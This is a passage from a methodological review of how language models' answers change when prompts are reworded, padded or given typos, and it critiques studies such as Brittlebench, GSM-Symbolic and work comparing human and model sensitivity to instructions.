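These tests compared the size of the changes but not their direction. Suppose paraphrases raise the log-odds by 1 in half the scenarios and lower them by 1 in the other half. An edit that raises the log-odds by 1 every time would change the outputs about as much, but only the edit would favour one group. Yang and colleagues don't give the average signed shift for the paraphrases, so the result doesn't rule out a consistent effect of race. Unintended wording differences may also have contributed. DiscrimEval has 9,450 combinations of 70 scenarios, nine ages, three genders and five races, so it is probably the set in which most prompts differed by more than race.

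### When token probabilities aren't available

Yang and colleagues compute JSD and KL from the model's next-token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide and which are of little use for comparing free text. A tester can instead run the original prompt, the fact edit and the paraphrase repeatedly, and compare how often each answer, or each category of reply, appears.

This works only if each version gets the same number of outputs, because small samples inflate the JSD. Even then, the inflation may not cancel completely, because it also depends on how varied the answers are. The difference in approval rates doesn't have this problem, and it also shows the direction of the change.

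### Splitting variation into facts, wording and sampling

One matched paraphrase is a single draw from all the ways to reword a prompt. With more model calls, a tester can write each version of the fact in many wordings, sample several outputs to each prompt, and calculate how much of the variation comes from each source. Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, use this formula:

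Var(v) = Var_f(E[v | f]) + E_f[Var_w(E[v | f, w])] + E[Var(v | f, w)]

Here v is the answer as a number, f the fact, w the wording, and E an average. The first term is the variance between the average answers for different facts. The second is the variance between wordings of the same fact, and the third is the variance between repeated outputs to the same prompt. Kunievsky and Evans call these purpose sensitivity, articulation sensitivity and model uncertainty. Dividing each term by the total variance gives shares that add up to 1.

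For the expense claim, we can count "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The approval rates below are those from our earlier example, plus an invented rate of 25% for the reworded $62 claim:

| Price | Original wording | Rewording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $42 | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| $62 | 15% | 25% | 20% |

The overall approval rate is 52.5%, and the variance splits as follows:

| Source | Calculation | Variance | Share |
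|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Each price's average is 32.5 points from the overall rate: 0.325² | 0.1056 | 42% |
| Wording | Each rate is 5 points from the average for its price: 0.05² | 0.0025 | 1% |
| Sampling | Average of p(1 − p) over the four prompts | 0.1413 | 57% |
| Total | 0.525 × 0.475 | 0.2494 | 100% |

The rewording lowers approval by 10 points at $42 and raises it by 10 points at $62. Averaged over both prices, approval is 52.5% with either wording, so a tester who compared only these averages would conclude that wording has no effect. The formula detects the effect because it compares the wordings separately at each price.

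For answers that are categories, such as holiday destinations, Kunievsky and Evans use entropy instead of variance. This adds a term for the fact to the split between wording and sampling noise from our discussion of entropy scores. In the expense example, the shares become 33%, 1% and 65%. Entropy and variance give different shares, so anyone reporting them has to say which measure they used.

### Moving boxes, tablets and flights

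Kunievsky and Evans tested five Llama and Gemma models on 15 everyday questions, such as how many trucks to rent for a given number of boxes. Each question had three versions of the fact, 50 wordings and 50 outputs per prompt, or 7,500 outputs in total. To reword a question, GPT-4o mini translated it through two other languages and back into English. The models answered in free text at a temperature of 1, and GPT-4o mini extracted the number from each answer. A selection of the results shows how widely the shares varied:

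| Question and changed fact | Model | Fact | Wording | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks needed, by number of boxes | Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4% | 4.8% | 92.8% |
| Trucks needed, by number of boxes | Llama 3.3 70B | 80.5% | 2.3% | 17.3% |
| How long a supply of tablets lasts, by amount | Llama 3.1 8B | 31.6% | 9.3% | 59.0% |
| How long a supply of tablets lasts, by amount | Llama 3.3 70B | 94.7% | 0.6% | 4.8% |
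| Travel time to Sydney, by city of departure | Gemma 3 27B | 1.1% | 37.9% | 61.0% |

They also divide the fact's share by the combined share of fact and wording, which leaves out sampling noise. For the trucks, this ratio is 0.33 for the 8B model and 0.97 for the 70B model. The 70B model has the highest ratio in four of the five subject areas, though often by a modest margin.

A small share doesn't always mean a small response. Multiplying the shares for the trucks by the total variances shows that the 8B model's average answer varied more with the number of boxes than the 70B model's did, with standard deviations of 9 and 1.4 trucks. The 8B model's fact share was low because its individual answers varied so much more, with a standard deviation of 58 trucks. A few absurd answers could produce figures like these.

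Errors in extracting the numbers can have the same effect. One question was how many kilos a person on a diet would lose in 30 days. Gemma 3 12B's answers had a variance of about 30 million, which is a standard deviation of about 5,500 kilos. The extraction model may sometimes have returned calories instead. Whatever the reason, a fact share of 1% based on such numbers doesn't measure the model's sensitivity to the diet. Testers should look at the raw answers and report a version of the result that excludes impossible values.

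Sampling noise also adds to the measured wording share, as it does in Cox and colleagues' measure. With 50 outputs per prompt, a model whose variation is nearly all sampling noise would have a measured wording share of about 2% even if wording had no effect. Sampling noise could therefore account for almost half of the 8B model's 4.8% wording share for the trucks.

The rewordings may also have increased the wording share. Kunievsky and Evans used GPT-4o mini both to translate the questions and to check that their meaning hadn't changed. They then kept the 50 paraphrases of each question, out of 500, that were furthest apart by embedding. This gives a wide range of wordings, but it also favours any paraphrases whose meaning had changed.

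The shares also depend on which facts the tester chooses. If we replaced the $62 claim with one for $48, the right answer would be "yes" in both cases, and a perfect model would have a fact share of zero. More extreme values usually raise the fact share. The shares are therefore useful for comparing models on the same prompts, but not for comparing tasks.

The measured effect of changing a prompt depends on which property of the output is measured. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, had 12 models list uses for a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 outputs per prompt for each model. Differences between prompts explained 36% of the variance in the originality of the ideas but only 4% of the variance in their number. Neither figure isolates the effect of wording, because some of the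 prompts added an example, a creative persona or step-by-step instructions.

### How much of a model's uncertainty comes from wording

Cox and colleagues divide uncertainty in a similar way but change only the wording. As we saw earlier, they measure the share of variation in embedded answers that lies between wordings, and with n outputs per wording, noise alone produces a share of about 1/n. If ρ is the measured share, a rough correction is

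true share ≈ (ρ − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

For Llama 2-Chat on trivia questions, this correction lowers the earlier shares from 38% to 26% with six outputs per wording, and from 53.5% to 7% with two. Both corrected shares describe the same model and questions, so they should be roughly equal.

The formula for ρ may explain the gap. Cox and colleagues add a small constant to the variation between wordings and twice that constant to the total, to avoid dividing by zero when all the answers are identical. In that case ρ is exactly 0.5, as though the wording caused half the variation, even though it made no difference.

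This affects their comparison of Llama 2-Chat with the base model it was trained from. They conclude that the chat model is more sensitive to wording, because its share was higher in every design. But a model that repeats itself more often would also get more of these artificial values of 0.5. With two outputs per wording, noise alone gives a share of 50%, so the artificial values can't raise the result above that baseline. In that design, the gap between the models on the trivia questions was only 0.7 points, compared with 4.0 points in the design with six outputs per wording. A real gap should have shrunk by only about 40% between the two designs. The chat model may still be slightly more sensitive, but much of the reported difference could come from the constant.

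In their other main result, which doesn't depend on this ratio, Cox and colleagues used the total variation in GPT-3.5's answers to predict which trivia answers were wrong. With 12 outputs to one wording, the AUC for telling wrong answers from right ones was 0.835. With three outputs to each of four wordings, it rose to 0.874. Even with only one output to each of six wordings, the AUC was 0.849, higher than with 12 outputs to one wording. An output to a new wording was more informative about the model's uncertainty than another output to the same wording. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are old models, though, and newer ones may react less to wording.

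### What a report must state

The table lists the information readers need to judge a test that edits a fact, using the invented name test from the start of this section as an example.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact edit, its size and the predicted effect | "Julia" for "James", one word; the answer should not change |
| The control, how closely its size matches, and how many paraphrases failed the check of meaning | One synonym per claim; all changed one word; two people checked 200 and rejected three |
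| The model version, settings, number of items and outputs per prompt | A dated model name, temperature 0.7, 1,000 claims, one output per prompt |
| The score for the repeated prompt, the control and the edit | Flip rates of 9%, 13% and 14% |
| The difference between the edit and the control, with its interval | 1 point, with a 90% interval from −1.5 to 3.5 |
| The direction of the changes | Name edit: 76 flips to "no" and 64 to "yes"; control: 66 and 64 |
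| The number of tests and the correction for them | One planned test, so no correction |
| The margin chosen before the run, if the report claims there is no effect | 5 points |

If a judge model scored the outputs, the report should also name it and show how much the results change with a different judge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* found that, in a safety benchmark, the choice among three judges accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. It recommends a small pilot with several prompts and judges to find the largest source of variation. Adding more items won't remove the variance that comes from using only one wording or one judge.

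A report that splits the variance also has to give the values of the fact, the number of wordings, the total variance, and whether the wording share was corrected for sampling noise. Only the total variance made it possible to notice that the diet answers were thousands of kilos apart.

The conclusion should state the comparison it is based on. The results in the table support the claim that changing James to Julia flipped no more answers than substituting a synonym did, to within 5 points. The broader claim that gender doesn't affect the model's answers would also require tests with other names, other ways of stating gender, and claims where the right answer is less obvious.

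## How much current models react to rewording

Recent models lose little accuracy when someone rewords a question cleanly, but more when typing errors or stray spaces break up its words. The broadest evidence comes from Brittlebench, which Romanou and colleagues ran on two commercial models and six open ones.

### Fifteen edits to benchmark questions

Brittlebench applies 15 edits to questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and GPQA. Word-level edits add typos, delete common words, merge or split words, or insert spaces. Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the prompt. Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase. Paraphrasing replaces words in the question, changes its syntax or rewrites it freely.

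The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost. Each group's figure is the loss from the edit that lowered accuracy most, and the paper's overall figure is the average of those four figures. The last column instead averages the paper's results for all 15 edits.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase | Average of the four groups | Average of all 15 edits |
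|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 | 2.58 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 | 5.13 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 3.57 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 6.63 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 | 4.60 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 | 4.23 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | −0.01 | 5.72 | 3.1 |
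| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 | 11.45 | 4.7 |

Measuring by the worst edit makes some models look much more fragile than others. By the paper's average, Llama 3.1 8B lost more than twice as much as GPT-5, but the two are close when all 15 edits count equally. The quotation-mark and persona edits account for much of Llama's high score. Llama also improved with every paraphrase, which lowers its figure in the last column.

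Opus 4.5's score fell by 0.38 points with the worst paraphrase. This is hardly evidence of an effect, because the score rose by 1.46 points when the prompt had extra spaces at both ends. The word-level drop of 6.49 points came from inserting up to ten spaces after about one character in ten, which splits many words. Typos lowered the score by 4.28 points, but the default setting aims to put typos in about half the words, and few users type like this. Adding spaces around punctuation lowered the score by only 0.19 points.

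The GPT-5 results are harder to explain. Ten very different edits, from splitting words to adding a persona, each lowered its score by 3.5 to 5.7 points. Adding spaces around punctuation lowered it by 3.68 points, but no other model lost more than 1.1 points from that edit. Because the losses are so similar, something else may have differed between these runs and the original one, such as the share of unreadable answers. The loss from paraphrasing is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 12.4 points when the six benchmarks are resampled.

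In Brittlebench, replacing words lowered the scores of the Qwen3 models and Llama 3.3 by 0.2 to 0.8 points across the six benchmarks. These small losses seem to conflict with Kostić and colleagues' finding that synonyms lowered models' MMLU scores by 7.72 points. But Kostić and colleagues' edits also changed technical terms in the answer options, and GPT-4o's paraphrases in Brittlebench may have made some questions easier.

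Romanou and colleagues also tested two open models on tasks that require longer outputs. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, word-level edits reduced the success rate of Qwen3 32B from 37.2% to 0.9% and that of Llama 3.3 70B from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models had copied the broken words into their code, for example by writing `numbe r` for `number`. Someone who needs a working program would still be left without one, but this doesn't show that the models misunderstood the task. On school mathematics problems, the same kind of edit lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score by only 3.2 points.

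### Reasoning before the answer

Step-by-step reasoning reduced the accuracy losses only slightly. Romanou and colleagues tested Opus 4.5 on prompts with three of the most damaging word-level edits: typos, deleted common words and inserted spaces. Accuracy fell by 2.79 points when the model answered directly and by 2.38 when it reasoned first.

This comparison left out questions where the software could not read an answer, which may explain why the model's accuracy on the unedited questions was 92.0% here but 78.6% in the main results. The same three edits lowered accuracy by an average of 5.1 points in the main results, so unreadable answers may account for much of that drop. The two analyses may also weight the benchmarks differently.

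Neither result measures how a model performs in its full reasoning mode, because asking for step-by-step reasoning is not the same thing and GPT-5 ran with minimal thinking. Both companies have since released newer models, so the table does not rank today's best systems.

### Item difficulty and prompt effects

Because average losses can hide changes on individual questions, Romanou and colleagues also split the variance in correctness into two parts:

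Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, D is the question, and P is the version of the prompt. The first term measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for the model. The second measures how much correctness varies between versions of the same question. If a model is right on 12 of 16 versions of a question, the variance within that question is 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19. A question the model always gets right or always gets wrong adds nothing to the second term.

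The second term, the variance within questions, accounted for about half the total variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. If the share is half and a model is right 80% of the time, its total variance is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, and 0.08 of that is within questions. Given two randomly chosen versions of a question, the model would then get one right and the other wrong about 16% of the time, even if its average accuracy hardly changed.

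These shares are upper bounds on the effect of the edits, because the second term includes sampling noise when each model answers each version only once. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 10% chance on the other half, whatever the wording. The variance between questions is 0.16 and the variance within them is 0.09, so the formula would attribute 36% of the variance to the prompt even though the edits had no effect. The problem is smaller for Opus 4.5, which ran at temperature zero.

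The prompt share also depends on which edits the tester chooses. Adding more typos would raise it without any change in the model. Like Hua and colleagues' stability figures, the share misses cases where an edit replaces one wrong answer with another.

### How far the rankings move

A single edit changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Each case is a comparison of the rankings on one benchmark before and after one edit. Even a swap between two adjacent models counts as a change.

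The rank correlations show more clearly how far the models moved. In a ranking of six models, swapping one pair of neighbours gives a correlation of 0.94, and swapping two separate pairs gives 0.89. Without worked examples in the prompt, the average correlation was between 0.84 and 0.89 for paraphrases and 0.82 for typos. It fell to 0.67 when quotation marks surrounded the prompt and to 0.63 with line breaks.

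Rewording therefore usually swaps a few models that are next to each other in the ranking, while padding changes the ranking more. The study doesn't report how often the ranking would change if the models answered the original questions again. Models with similar accuracy can be expected to swap places sometimes, and the average accuracies of Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B on the original questions differ by less than two points.

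### A small study of medical questions

In medicine, even a rare change of answer can matter. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models on prompts edited to replace medical terms or change the sentence structure. Each condition used 100 questions from MedMCQA, a multiple-choice dataset for medical training. The paper concludes that even minor variations can alter clinical advice and that medical models are not inherently safe.

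The measured changes are much smaller than this conclusion suggests. For GPT-3.5, the share of valid responses fell from 99.2% to 96.1% with new terms and to 94.2% with new syntax. Similarity to the reference answers fell from 92.1 out of 100 to 89.1 and 87.2, respectively. The other models declined by similar amounts. If a model gave 99 valid responses out of 100 in one condition and 94 out of 100 in another, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of 0.12.

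It is also unclear how often the advice changed. The conclusion says accuracy fell from 98–99% to 94–95%, but the main table of results has no row for accuracy, and these numbers resemble the response rates in that table. Some edits may also have changed the meaning. One example replaces "auscultation", which means listening to sounds inside the body, with "stethoscope", the instrument used for it. These problems make the study weak evidence of how often medical systems fail, though it is still a good reason to test them with reworded questions.

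### Changes inside 50 open models

A model can also process two versions of a prompt differently and still give the same answer. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* measured such hidden changes in 50 open models. The method masks the words of a question in every possible combination and records the log-odds of the right answer each time. From these it calculates interactions, which are the effects of words appearing together. For two words a and b, the interaction is

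I = v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(neither)

where v is the log-odds with only those words visible. In the expense claim, "$42" and "$50" might each raise the log-odds of "yes" by 0.2 alone but by 2 together. The interaction is then 1.6. Adding up all the interactions, plus the value with every word masked, gives the model's actual log-odds.

The study then changes the formatting of the prompt around the question and compares each large interaction before (I) and after (I′):

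change = |I − I′| / [½(|I| + |I′|)]

The score is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if the interaction reverses its sign. Average scores ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5 72B Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral 7B. For a single interaction that keeps its sign, a score of 1.27 means its size changed by a factor of about 4.5. Even when the answer stayed the same, most large interactions reversed their sign or changed by more than a factor of two.

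The answers may be more stable than these numbers suggest. The output depends on the sum of the interactions, so large changes can cancel out. Many of the masked questions are also unlike anything a user would write. The scores are more useful for comparing models, and models with lower scores tended to give the same answer across prompts more often.

Scores were lower with instruction training, larger models, worked examples in the prompt, and dense designs, in which every part of the network processes every token. A mixture of experts instead sends each token to only a few parts of the network, and the paper suggests that a small change to the prompt may send tokens to different parts. Another experiment, with paraphrases and reordered instructions, supported the same four conclusions.

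In Brittlebench, larger models didn't always lose less accuracy when the prompt changed. Llama 3.1 70B lost less than the 8B version, but Qwen3 4B lost less on average than Qwen3 8B. Worked examples didn't always help either. With them, Qwen3 8B's loss from quotation marks rose from 16.5 to 27.3 points.

### A proposed cause

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, try to explain why prompts with the same meaning can produce different outputs. They treat the model as a continuous function of its hidden state, the list of numbers that it computes at each layer. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for two versions of a prompt, and let Δh be the difference between them. For a small difference, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

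log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ ∇log π(y | h₀) · Δh

where π(y | h) is the probability of the next token y. The gradient ∇log π shows how quickly the log probability changes as each number in the hidden state changes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of the right-hand side is at most

‖∇log π(y | h₀)‖ × ‖Δh‖

where the double bars mean length. If this product is near zero, the two prompts must give nearly the same probability, as long as the approximation holds.

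Liu and Chu tested 11 small models with up to 4 billion parameters. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance ‖Δh‖ grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but the product of the two still rose. An image classifier, by contrast, moved images of the same class closer together in most of its stages. Liu and Chu conclude that language models are sensitive to wording because they spread similar prompts apart instead of clustering them.

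The change can be small even when the upper bound is high. If the gradient is (0.1, 0) and Δh is (0, 70), the bound is 7, but the estimated change is zero because the two vectors are perpendicular. The approximation is also least reliable when Δh is large, which is the case the theory is meant to explain.

The distances for the image classifier and the language models are also on different scales. Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 means they didn't do this for the language models. The distance may have grown partly because the vectors became longer. To show that the models fail to cluster prompts by meaning, we would also need to know how far apart prompts with different meanings are.

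Liu and Chu tested the role of Δh directly by copying the hidden state from one version of a prompt into the other. In Qwen1.5 4B, the average difference in log probability was 2.49 without copying, a factor of 12 in probability. It fell to 1.66 when they copied the state a quarter of the way through the layers, 1.06 at halfway and 0.73 at three quarters. This shows that the hidden state carries the difference, but almost any explanation would predict the same result, because a later copy leaves fewer layers in which the two computations can differ.

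The theory is more useful for comparing types of edit. In most of the models and datasets, typos moved the hidden state furthest, followed by odd spacing and punctuation, and then by paraphrases. Typos can break a familiar word into unusual tokens, whereas a paraphrase usually leaves most tokens intact. This ranking fits the Brittlebench results, where typos lowered most models' performance far more than paraphrases did. The evidence on word order is less clear, because the main text reports that reordering tokens moved the hidden state further than replacing them, while the appendix reports the opposite.

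### People given the same instructions

People also react to how a question is phrased, so it helps to know how much their answers change when judging models. All the studies above instead treat any reaction to a harmless edit as a fault. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave people and five open models the same variants of instructions for rating how offensive a text is and labeling the emotion it expresses.

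Each model gave 100 answers per text and instruction. For people, the figure was ten, each from a different person who saw only one version of the instruction. Li and colleagues then calculated the JSD between the answers to the original instruction and those to each variant:

| Task | Change to the instruction | JSD, five models | JSD, people | Significant for people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | A conjunction | 0.03–0.10 | 0.31 | No |
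| Offensiveness | Labels in reverse order | 0.18–0.48 | 0.32 | Yes (p < 0.05) |
| Offensiveness | Labels in capitals | 0.11–0.45 | 0.30 | No |
| Offensiveness | Labels with a different level of detail | 0.35–0.57 | 0.35 | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Offensiveness | Definitions added | 0.16–0.33 | 0.33 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Emotion | A conjunction | 0.02–0.04 | 0.32 | No |
| Emotion | Typos in the labels | 0.14–0.35 | 0.34 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
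| Emotion | Synonyms for the labels | 0.35–0.48 | 0.44 | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Emotion | "Be careful with your answer" added | 0.04–0.09 | 0.34 | Yes (p < 0.05) |

Across all the variants, the average JSD was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. Most of the human figure probably comes from differences between the people and from having only ten answers, since small samples inflate the JSD. Even a new conjunction gave a score of 0.31 or 0.32 for people. The higher average therefore doesn't show that people are more sensitive to wording. The models' scores varied much more from one edit to another, with a standard deviation of 0.14 compared with 0.03 for people.

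Changing the labels had the clearest effect on both groups. The label changes with p-values below 0.001 are the only human results certain to remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the 18 tests. Some of this effect is reasonable, because new labels can change which answers a person can give, and a synonym for an emotion may not mean quite the same thing. These edits therefore don't always count as wording changes under our definitions.

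According to the paper's summary, typos and reversed labels affected people less than they affected models. This is probably true on average, but both changes significantly affected people in one of the two tasks. Asking for care significantly affected people's emotion labels and had almost no effect on the models' labels.

If new labels change people's answers on a subjective task, a similar change in a model's answers is not clear evidence that the model is over-sensitive. Capital letters are a better test, because they had no significant effect on people but a large one on some models. To compare people and models properly, a tester would need the same number of answers from each. The tester would also need a second group of people who see the original instruction, to show how much two groups differ by chance.

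Li and colleagues did not test questions with a single right answer, such as our expense claim. On those questions, a model's wrong answer would still be wrong even if people gave the same one. But if staff who read the policy also answered the two versions differently, the tester should first check whether the rewording had changed the rules.

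## What stable or changing answers show about reasoning

Whether a model's answers stay the same when a prompt is reworded is not enough to show whether the model is reasoning, because other processes can produce the same results. A system that reasons about the meaning of a prompt should give answers that depend on the facts and not on the wording. Many people also infer the reverse, taking stable answers as proof of reasoning and changed answers as proof that there is none.

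### Other causes of the same answers

Suppose a model answers "yes" to the original expense claim, the reworded claim and the claim from Harbour Grill. It may have compared $42 with the limit, but it would also give these answers if it had memorized the claim from its training data or always answered "yes". A model that misread the policy as excluding dinners would be just as stable, because it would answer "no" to all three.

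By Bayes' rule, a result supports reasoning over a rival explanation only if it is more likely under reasoning:

odds after the test = odds before × P(result | reasoning) / P(result | rival)

Suppose a model that reasons well would approve all three claims 95% of the time. An always-"yes" model would approve them every time, so the likelihood ratio is 0.95 and a pass slightly favours the always-"yes" explanation. If we add the false $62 claim, the reasoning model might get all four right 90% of the time, but the always-"yes" model never would, so a pass would rule out that explanation.

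Answers that change are just as hard to interpret. Suppose a problem takes three calculations, and a model always chooses the right ones but gets each one right 95% of the time. It will solve the problem 86% of the time (0.95³). If it answers two versions of the problem independently, it will get one right and the other wrong 24% of the time, even though it uses the same method for both.

Answers can also change because the question is ambiguous, because the model gives two answers almost equal probability, or because it has no method that works for both versions of the prompt. A flip rate doesn't distinguish between these causes.

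### Stability and quality in "Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI"

In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on 19 science, mathematics and economics problems. Each problem appeared in eight versions, including a paraphrase, a reordering of the facts, a longer text and a business setting. The models answered each version once at a temperature of 0.7.

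The score for an answer is the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of a reference solution. A result counts as stable if the score changes by less than 0.05 from the original problem to the edited one.

| Model | Mean similarity to the reference | Mean size of the change | Stable results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes-4-70B | 0.667 | 0.086 | 50.7% |
| Hermes-4-405B | 0.618 | 0.109 | 67.1% |
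| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.529 | 0.072 | 69.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.514 | 0.049 | 79.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.470 | 0.107 | 67.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.445 | 0.211 | 27.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.441 | 0.143 | 64.5% |

Qwen3-30B-A3B was the most stable model, but its solutions were less similar to the references than those of Hermes-4-70B, which was stable only half the time. Cosine similarity doesn't measure correctness, so these scores don't show that Qwen3-30B-A3B often repeats its mistakes. A model that replied "I can't solve this" every time would also be perfectly stable. We therefore don't know how many problems either model solved, or how often a rewording changed its final answer.

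The stability rates also include comparisons that don't belong in an invariance test. The percentages are consistent with 152 results per model (79.6% is 121 of 152), which would cover all eight versions of the 19 problems. One version is the unchanged problem, which should serve as a baseline for sampling noise. Another contrasts the problem with alternative scenarios, and the paper says this version doesn't strictly preserve the meaning. Every model scored lower on it, by an average of 0.09 to 0.45.

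With only one output per version, a model may look unstable just because its outputs vary even when the prompt stays the same. The 1,024-token limit could have added to this apparent instability for models that write long reasoning traces, such as DeepSeek-R1, by cutting off some solutions before the answer.

De Zarzà and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to be less robust than smaller ones from the same family. Their table clearly supports this only for Qwen3. The larger gpt-oss model was more robust than the smaller one on both measures, and the larger Hermes model had more stable results but bigger changes on average. The paper also lists DeepSeek-R1-0528 at 70 billion parameters, about a tenth of its actual size.

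Differences between individual models are also uncertain. The paper reports ten significant differences among the 21 pairs of models, but the difference between Qwen3-30B and Hermes-4-70B is not one of them. Only two would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, both between Qwen3-30B and a gpt-oss model. The ranking can support the claim that Qwen3-30B's solutions to these 19 problems stayed about equally similar to the references, but not a claim about which model reasons better.

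### New names and numbers in GSM-Symbolic

A test with known answers avoids the problem of consistent errors. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, into templates and filled in new names and numbers to make 50 versions of each. New names are an irrelevant change, while new numbers are a relevant one because they alter the right answer, but not the method of solving the problem.

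A model that had memorised the published answers would fail on the new numbers. Most of the 25 models did lose accuracy, and the paper suggests that language models imitate solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning. The table shows some of the results, along with those for questions that also had an irrelevant clause:

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
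|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |

The losses in the second column are modest, and Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) argue in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* that many could be due to chance. Their method gives a score of 88% on 100 questions a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 93%, which includes Phi-3.5-mini's score on the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues had found significant losses in most of the models they tested for significance, but their test treated the score on the original questions as exact.

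In a later version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results would not be significant under these critics' assumptions, but reject those assumptions. They argue that a true reasoner that can solve a question should also solve every version in which only the names differ, rather than succeed on each with some probability. Gemma 2 9B didn't solve every version, even though it always picked the most likely token.

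This is a fair objection to treating all questions as equally difficult, and checking each question separately tests invariance better than comparing averages. But that test requires perfect reliability. If a model is close to making an arithmetic mistake, changing a name in the question can be enough to cause it, so a failure doesn't prove that the model never had the right method.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open models and allowed for differences in difficulty between templates. They fitted the model

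log[P(correct) / P(wrong)] = a + b × V + u_t

where V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version, and u_t is the difficulty of template t. The effect of the new versions, b, was significant for eight of the 20 models before any correction for multiple tests. Chance alone would produce about one such result, so the effect is probably real for some models. The other 12 results don't establish invariance, since there were only 100 original questions to compare with.

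The new questions also tended to contain larger numbers. In the template that Mirzadeh and colleagues published as an example, the original question is about 62 toys, while the new versions use a total between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated how often two models would get all the sums in this template right with smaller and larger numbers. For Phi-3.5-mini, the larger numbers lowered the estimate from 86.6% to 82.1%, a drop of 4.5 points, compared with the 5.9 points it lost on the benchmark. For Llama 3 8B, the estimates differed by less than a point. The two sets of questions therefore weren't equally hard, though one template isn't enough to tell how much of the total loss comes from arithmetic.

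To control for this, Długosz and colleagues added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question. For our expense claim, the sum is log₁₀ 42 + log₁₀ 50, or about 3.3. When the statistical model included this sum, the effect of the new versions was no longer significant for four of the eight language models.

Whether an arithmetic slip counts as a failure of reasoning depends on how one defines reasoning. Ivanova and colleagues count only turning the text into calculations as reasoning, not carrying the calculations out. Mirzadeh and colleagues also wanted to test logic rather than arithmetic, so the larger numbers are a design flaw by their own standard.

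Długosz and colleagues then tried to find out why the eight models lost accuracy by using prompts with different worked examples. When Phi-2 wrote a short program and a computer did the sums, its loss was no longer statistically significant, which suggests that its problem was arithmetic. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, lost accuracy only with the standard prompt, which the researchers attribute to patterns learned in training. These explanations are tentative because they rest on which results were significant, and an effect can be significant with one prompt but not another even if it has hardly changed.

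### Adding a clause that shouldn't matter

Irrelevant clauses caused far larger losses in accuracy. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The smaller kiwis still count toward the total, so the answer is 190. o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five and answered 185.

Mirzadeh and colleagues take this as evidence that the models turn statements into calculations without understanding them. They also gave some models eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause, so the prompt contained the right calculation. These examples made little difference for Llama 3 8B and Phi-3.

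A person might also wonder why the question mentions the small kiwis. In a school problem, nearly every number is there for a reason, so a reader could guess that Oliver threw the small ones away. An error made this way would come from a reasonable guess about the question rather than a failure to reason about it.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tested this explanation on the newer models GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released the questions with irrelevant clauses, so Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 questions from the benchmark. Across all 945 questions, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study.

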